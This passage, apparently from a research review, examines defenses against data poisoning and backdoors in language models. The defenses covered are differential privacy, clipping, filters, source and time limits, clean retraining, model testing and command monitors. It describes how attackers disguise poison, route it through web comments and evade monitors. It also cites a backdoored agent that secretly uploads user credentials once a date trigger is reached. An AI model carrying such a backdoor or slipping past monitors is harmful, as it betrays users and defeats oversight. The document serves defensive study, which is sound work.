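The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table applies the group formula to these values.

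| Poisoned sequences (m) | Factor e^(mε) | Probability added by δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000001% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.8% |
| 12 | 26 billion | 46% |
| 13 | 200 billion | Over 100% |
| 250 | About 10²¹⁷ | Over 100% |

With 13 poisoned sequences, the added probability alone is more than 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee, however small p₀ is. Keeping the factor at 2 for 250 sequences would require an ε about 700 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

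The guarantee is weaker for documents because it protects individual sequences. A 1,680-token poisoned document, like those Souly and colleagues used, would cover at least two sequences. VaultGemma's developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. An attacker with 250 documents could therefore control several thousand sequences. Inserting a document could also change how the pipeline packs other documents into sequences, and the guarantee doesn't cover those changes.

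A guarantee for each user would be much stronger against an attacker who publishes everything under one name. All 250 documents would then count as one change, and the factor for ε = 2 would be only 7.4. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, recommends user-level privacy when data can be clearly linked to users. Web text rarely can be, and an attacker can publish under many names.

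The group formula is a general bound, and a more careful analysis of DP-SGD can give a tighter one. VaultGemma's settings suggest that even the best analysis would not give a meaningful guarantee for 250 sequences. Training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence appeared about four times. In the worst case, 250 poisoned sequences all push the parameters in the same direction with gradients of length C, for a combined push of about 1,000C. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the noise partly cancels across steps and typically totals about 0.61 × √100,000 × C, or 190C, in that direction. That is far larger than a single sequence's push of 4C, but only about a fifth of the combined push.

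### What more data changes

More data can still help, although N is not in the formula. If the dataset and the batches both grow tenfold, each example is just as likely as before to be in a given batch, so the same noise multiplier and number of steps give the same ε. But the developer divides the noise by a batch size ten times larger, so the noise disturbs the average gradient only a tenth as much.

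The developer could use this advantage to protect larger groups instead. With 250 times as much data and batches 250 times as large, they could add 250 times as much noise without making the average gradient any noisier. A group of 250 sequences would then have roughly the protection that one sequence has in VaultGemma. So if the noise in the average stays the same, the size of the protected group grows in proportion to N.

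This should eventually defeat an attacker with a fixed number of documents, but VaultGemma's guarantee limits the influence of any one sequence among about 13 billion. Extending it to 250 sequences in this way would take more than 3,000 trillion tokens and 250 times as much computation.

### The cost in quality and computation

Private training already takes a lot of computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is 53,000 per parameter rather than the compute-optimal 20. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide computation under privacy constraints in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, and their results guided VaultGemma's settings. Sinha and McKenna summarize the main advice as training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

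Even so, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the factual content in the models' writing was correct. On topics from Wikipedia, VaultGemma averaged 22.0%, compared with 26.6% to 29.3% for the non-private Gemma models.

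The loss of knowledge is hard to avoid because the method treats poison and rare facts alike. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially hasn't learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. For the model, a backdoor repeated in 250 documents is much like a fact that appears in many sequences.

### Early tests on small models

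Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the function it minimizes and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacker chose which examples to alter and adjusted them step by step to bring the resulting model closer to the target. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples. They achieved less than the theory allows, so privacy seemed to protect better than the proof guarantees, although a stronger attack might have come closer to that limit.

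Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, asked whether clipping and noise could help without a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had observed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and that the gradients point in different directions.

One test used a simple classifier retrained on 10,000 shopping records plus poison meant to make it misclassify one chosen record. With a single poisoned example, tight clipping reduced attack success from 46.6% to 9.3%. When the attacker could add several, reducing the clipping limit from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Reducing the limit below 0.1 brought no further benefit.

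Hong and colleagues explain that several clipped gradients in one batch can together change the model enough for the attack to succeed. Noise was harder for the attacker to overcome than clipping. At one setting, the attacker needed an average of 27.5 poisoned examples and succeeded only 7.1% of the time, but the classifier lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

A related result suggests that private pretraining could make a classifier harder to poison in later training. When the researchers first trained the classifier with mild clipping and noise, then retrained it normally on poisoned data, the attacker needed 3.47 examples on average instead of 1.79.

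Clipping did not help against every attack. A clipping limit of 2.0 slightly increased the loss of accuracy from the availability attack of Steinhardt and colleagues.

### Tests on language models

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in Meta's language model Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the model on 67,349 short texts to classify sentiment. Some of the texts contained the trigger "cf" and carried the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the average attack success rate over five runs.

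| Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned texts, reduced its success by about half with 673, and made almost no difference with 3,367. Accuracy on clean texts fell from about 96% to 94% with ε = 8, and to 88–90% with ε = 1.

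Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the group guarantee. The protection does weaken as the number of poisoned examples grows, but the guarantee cannot explain how strong the protection was. For 67 examples, the factor e^(mε) is about 10²⁹ with ε = 1 and 10²³³ with ε = 8, so neither setting guarantees any protection. If the guarantee were responsible, reducing ε from 8 to 1 should have protected against about eight times as many poisons, but it made little difference in the experiment. Clipping may account for much of the protection, but the experiment did not test clipping without noise.

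Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) made that comparison in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, although they studied memorized secrets rather than poisoning. They added email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each, then tried to make the model reveal them. The table shows the fewest repetitions tested at which the model revealed at least half of the secrets.

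| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Clipping alone raised the number in two of the four models. With both clipping and noise, the researchers recovered no secrets, even after 50 repetitions, even though the group guarantee allows a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸ at that count. Learning a secret from repeated copies differs from learning to respond to a trigger, but both depend on a few examples having a lasting effect.

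### Clipping without a useful guarantee

Clipping can therefore force an attacker to supply more poison even when the formal guarantee is meaningless. In these tests, the attacker needed up to about five times as many poisoned examples. If the same were true of the gibberish backdoor, the attacker would need 1,250 documents instead of 250, which is still only about 0.0005% of 260 million documents.

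If a backdoor builds up over separate gradient steps, as Souly and colleagues suggest, clipping shrinks each poisoned step but doesn't limit how many there are. An attacker might also write examples whose gradients are already below the clipping threshold. Clipping shrinks clean gradients too, so a developer might raise the learning rate to compensate, which can make the attack easier.

Adding noise protects better than clipping alone but reduces accuracy more. Waheed and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so their results don't show whether the larger number of poisoned examples an attack then needs would stay constant as N grows. They also tested only fine-tuning, where a model learns much less from scratch than in pretraining, so the accuracy loss there is a poor guide to the loss from protecting a model during pretraining.

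## Defenses whose strength does not depend on the poisoned share

Clipping and noise cannot distinguish poison from rare facts, but a developer can also use a document's content, publisher and date, as well as the finished model's behavior. Defenses that use this information can work as well in a very large dataset as in a small one. To defeat them, an attacker has to make the poison look ordinary, spread it over many sources or wait.

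### Filters that judge one document at a time

A per-document filter applies the same test, such as a quality score or a language model check for suspicious text, to every document. Unlike an outlier detector, it doesn't compare each document with the rest of the dataset, so adding clean documents doesn't change the result for a poisoned one. The filter's recall r, the share of poisoned documents it catches, therefore stays the same as the dataset grows.

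If the attack needs T poisoned documents in the training set, the attacker must submit an average of

T / (1 − r).

The table shows this number for T = 250.

| Recall (r) | Documents submitted | Share of 260 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 266 | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.0002% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.001% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.1% |

A filter with 99% recall forces the attacker to write a hundred times as many documents to get the same number through, though this matters less if they can generate text automatically. Raising recall from 90% to 99% helps far more than raising it from 6% to 50%. These figures assume that the filter catches or misses each document roughly independently. If the documents all follow one template, the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

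### The clean data a filter removes

A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents removes 2.6 million of the 260 million, but this should have little effect on a model's loss. According to the corrected scaling formula used earlier for partitioned pretraining, removing a random 10% of 260 billion tokens would raise the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model by only about 0.005, from 2.10. Removing half would raise it by 0.04.

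However, if a filter flags unusual text, its false alarms are likely to fall disproportionately on rare languages, specialist notation and odd formats, which a model has few other chances to learn.

Developers already filter web text heavily to improve its quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often poisoned comments on web pages would survive this filtering. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced comments in the saved pages with poisoned text, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

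Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters passed 5.5% of the pages that still contained them. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages.

The filters account for a factor of about 18 in that number. They make the attack harder by discarding more than nine tenths of all pages with comments, not by detecting poison. They passed only 7.2% of pages with natural comments.

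The estimate covers a single pipeline and may overstate how many sites accept automated comments. The target of 250 is also uncertain because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, whereas these comments averaged 37.5 words. In separate training runs, Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company over a competitor. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest amount of poison they gave it, about 520,000 tokens or roughly 10,000 comments of that length, raised its preference for the chosen company by 11 percentage points.

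### Poison that looks ordinary

A filter's recall on known attacks is a poor predictor of its recall on disguised ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on both kinds of attack. Two of the filters, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge, caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset that used a conspicuous made-up word as its trigger.

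They then made poison with no such word. They told one model to favor a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable approval of it. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still tended to name the subject as their favorite.

Neither filter caught more than 6% of this poison, even when the researchers gave it detailed information about the attack. The basic versions had flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they were hardly better than removing examples at random. At 6% recall, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter has to submit only 16 extra.

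This result is less alarming for large datasets because adding clean data should dilute the attack, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned. When poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones, success depended on their share rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also hid a triggered version of the attack from the filters, but half of its training examples were poisoned.

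*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a smaller share of poison, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers. Most filter settings found none of them, and the best missed more than half. An attacker can make up for a filter that misses more than half by submitting fewer than twice as many poisoned examples.

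A developer could rewrite every document instead of deciding which to keep. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting with a language model removed the poison from gibberish documents but preserved about two thirds of the false claims in another kind of attack. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish backdoor that needs only 250 documents. It did not stop the attack by Draganov and colleagues, which gives a model hidden preferences. After another model paraphrased every answer in the training data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favorite religion in 44% of tests, compared with 64% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data.

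*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine several media, ranks examples by features meant to reveal their joint influence on the model. Poisoned examples need this influence to work, so it is harder to disguise. The filter doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. But the influence depends partly on how often the attack's pattern occurs, so a few hundred examples may still be hard to find in a web-scale dataset.

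Attackers can also adapt to any filter they can run themselves. Developers of open datasets often publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can use them while preparing the text. The defense therefore depends on the filter's recall on documents the attacker expects it to miss, which could be much lower than its recall on a standard test set.

### Counting sources instead of documents

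If a developer accepts at most ten documents from any one source, an attacker who needs 250 documents must control at least 25 sources. If a filter also removes 99% of the poison, the attacker needs 2,500 sources. These numbers don't depend on the dataset's size, as long as the developer keeps the same cap when the dataset grows.

Partition voting can also assign data by source. If the developer hashes the source's name instead of the document's text, everything from that source goes to the same base model. A certificate with a radius of two then covers two malicious sources, however many documents each one supplies. But sources vary greatly in size, so the partitions may be very uneven.

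As with teacher ensembles, counting sources suits a few known suppliers better than the open web, where one attacker can pose as many sources.

Comments create a further problem because the people who write them don't own the page. An attacker could place one comment on each of 250 reputable sites, and a cap on documents per domain would have no effect. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly treat a page as a single document, without separating the main text from what visitors add.

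They suggest three remedies but did not test them.

- Remove comments during text extraction, or apply stricter filters to them.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Compare copies of a page saved at different times, and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

Their results for online advertising suggest that the first remedy, removing comments, could work well. Advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load, so their text never reaches the training data, however many an attacker buys. Removing comments would exclude poisoned comments just as completely, but it would also discard useful discussions.

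Website software could also help. WordPress ran 85.2% of the sampled pages that had comments, so requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post on that one platform would protect many sites.

All source-based defenses need provenance records, which show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. A developer who discovers a malicious source can also use these records to find everything else it supplied. The records need more than a domain name, because a domain's owner can change. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains still listed in published datasets and control what later users downloaded. A checksum, a short code computed from the original text, would reveal such a replacement, but not poison that was there from the start.

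### Limiting when the attack happens

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the duration of an attack rather than the number of documents or sources. It gives each training example a birth date, the time when it first became available. The attacker may insert or remove any number of examples but cannot directly set their dates.

The attack is measured by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. Posting a million documents over one month gives an attack the same duration as posting 250 over one month.

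Temporal aggregation trains one base model per period, for example each month, on the data from the last n months. The k most recent models vote on each prediction. An attack that began τ months ago can have affected only the last τ models. The prediction is safe if the winner would stay ahead even with all τ of those models voting for the runner-up.

With 24 models in complete agreement, the winner survives 11 changed votes, so the certificate covers any attack that began within the last 11 months. For an attack of limited duration, the number of affected models is at most

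τ + n − 1,

where τ is now the duration in months. If each model trains on three months of data, for example, an attack lasting four months can affect six models. Training on more months at a time therefore weakens this guarantee.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by having models sort 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. Each month's headlines were classified using only models trained on earlier months. With 24 models trained on one month each, the method certified a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Its accuracy was slightly below the best single model's 54%.

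The defense requires little extra training if a developer already trains a new classifier every month, because the old classifiers can keep voting. As in partitioned fine-tuning, the guarantee did not cover the pretrained language model that all the classifiers shared.

An attacker can exceed the limit by starting early and spreading the documents over many months. If 250 documents appear over 13 months, they could reach 13 of the 24 models, more than the certificate allows. But each model would train on only about 19 of them, which may be too few to plant a backdoor in practice.

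Applying the method to language models would be harder. A full guarantee would require pretraining each voter on text from a different period, with the same loss of quality as other ways of splitting the data. Models trained on older text would also lack information about recent events and could outvote the newer models that have it. Even in the headline tests, a single model's accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26% when its training data covered the last twelve months instead of the last month.

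Reliable dates are also hard to get. A site's owner can display any publication date, so it is safer to use the date when a crawler first saw the text. A pipeline that dates whole pages would give a new comment on an old article the article's date, and the developer would have to compare saved copies of the page to find out when the comment appeared.

### Further training on clean data

A developer with trusted text could train on it last, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. This requires a separate final stage, because ordinary shuffling spreads poisoned documents throughout training.

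Souly and colleagues took Pythia models that had learned to switch from English to German and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. In the three cases tested, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at first, then slowly became less effective.

How quickly attack success declined depended on how densely and how often the poison had appeared. In one case, success fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three cases, so they draw no conclusion about which mixtures make the attack last longest.

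In another run, the model trained on five batches of pure poison shortly before the end of pretraining. The attack's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which made a tester less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

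Fine-tuning on clean data worked better. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples almost removed a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning, regardless of how many poisoned examples came first. Clean data may also make later poisoning harder. When the poisoned examples came at the end, the attacker needed more of them after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

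Training directly against the planted behavior took far fewer examples, but a developer would have to know what that behavior was.

Newer experiments with ordinary post-training give conflicting results. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations and safety examples. With 0.1% poison, pretraining had increased the preference for the chosen company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. At the same poison share, Hu and colleagues' more effective backdoor still worked on over 90% of prompts after clean post-training.

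The trigger may explain the difference. The preference for a company affects answers to ordinary questions, so training on clean conversations may change it. With a backdoor, training on clean data that never contain the trigger does little to directly change how the model responds to the trigger. But the experiments also used different models, training data and measures of success, so they do not establish this explanation.

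### Testing the finished model

Fendley and colleagues distinguish between hiding poisoned data and hiding a poisoned model. An attack can succeed at the first and fail at the second. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was. A judge model flagged every evaluation of these models, but it also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a positive result was not conclusive. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many turns, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

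Direct questioning worked substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Ordinary benchmarks are also less effective at detecting behavior that depends on a trigger. In *SilentCall*, an agent secretly uploaded the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached 2026. On a test of truthfulness, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model trained the same way without poison.

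*SilentCall* found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, could expose a backdoor. At the lowest temperature, the poisoned models issued the harmful command on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests. At a very high temperature, they issued it on 2% to 4%, while the clean comparison model never did in 12,000 trials.

A defender can run this test without knowing the trigger, but needs a way to recognize the harmful command. The researchers searched for its exact text, which a real defender would not know. They also trained the poisoned models on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *SilentCall* found that too much poison makes a backdoor appear without its trigger, so the leak might be much smaller when 250 poisoned documents are mixed with millions of clean ones.

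The same uncertainty applies to another test, which measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's parameters. The poisoned models' parameters moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as those of clean models trained with the same method. The defender has to train a clean model to make this comparison, and a few hundred poisoned documents in a large dataset might not cause a noticeable difference.

### Checking each action before it happens

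A monitor can look for harmful actions as the model attempts them, instead of searching for the trigger. *SilentCall* tested one that checks every command an agent issues. A small classifier first labels the command safe, warning or critical. A language model then uses the surrounding conversation to check whether the user's request justifies each critical command.

The table shows the results on 10,007 commands. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate commands that the monitor flagged.

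| Monitor | Harmful commands caught | False alarms | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

The researchers recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B, which needs no outside service. An agent that issues 200 legitimate commands a day would trigger three or four false alarms.

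The monitor's result doesn't depend directly on how many poisoned examples planted the backdoor or how much clean data surrounded them. But the perfect detection rate covers only one harmful command, repeated in different conversations that were also used to train the poisoned models. The command was not in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but the test does not show how many other harmful commands the classifier would recognize.

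An attacker could choose an action that looks routine for the task, which the judge would be unlikely to flag. Command monitoring also does not protect against poisoning that changes only what a model writes, for example by making it favor one company's products.
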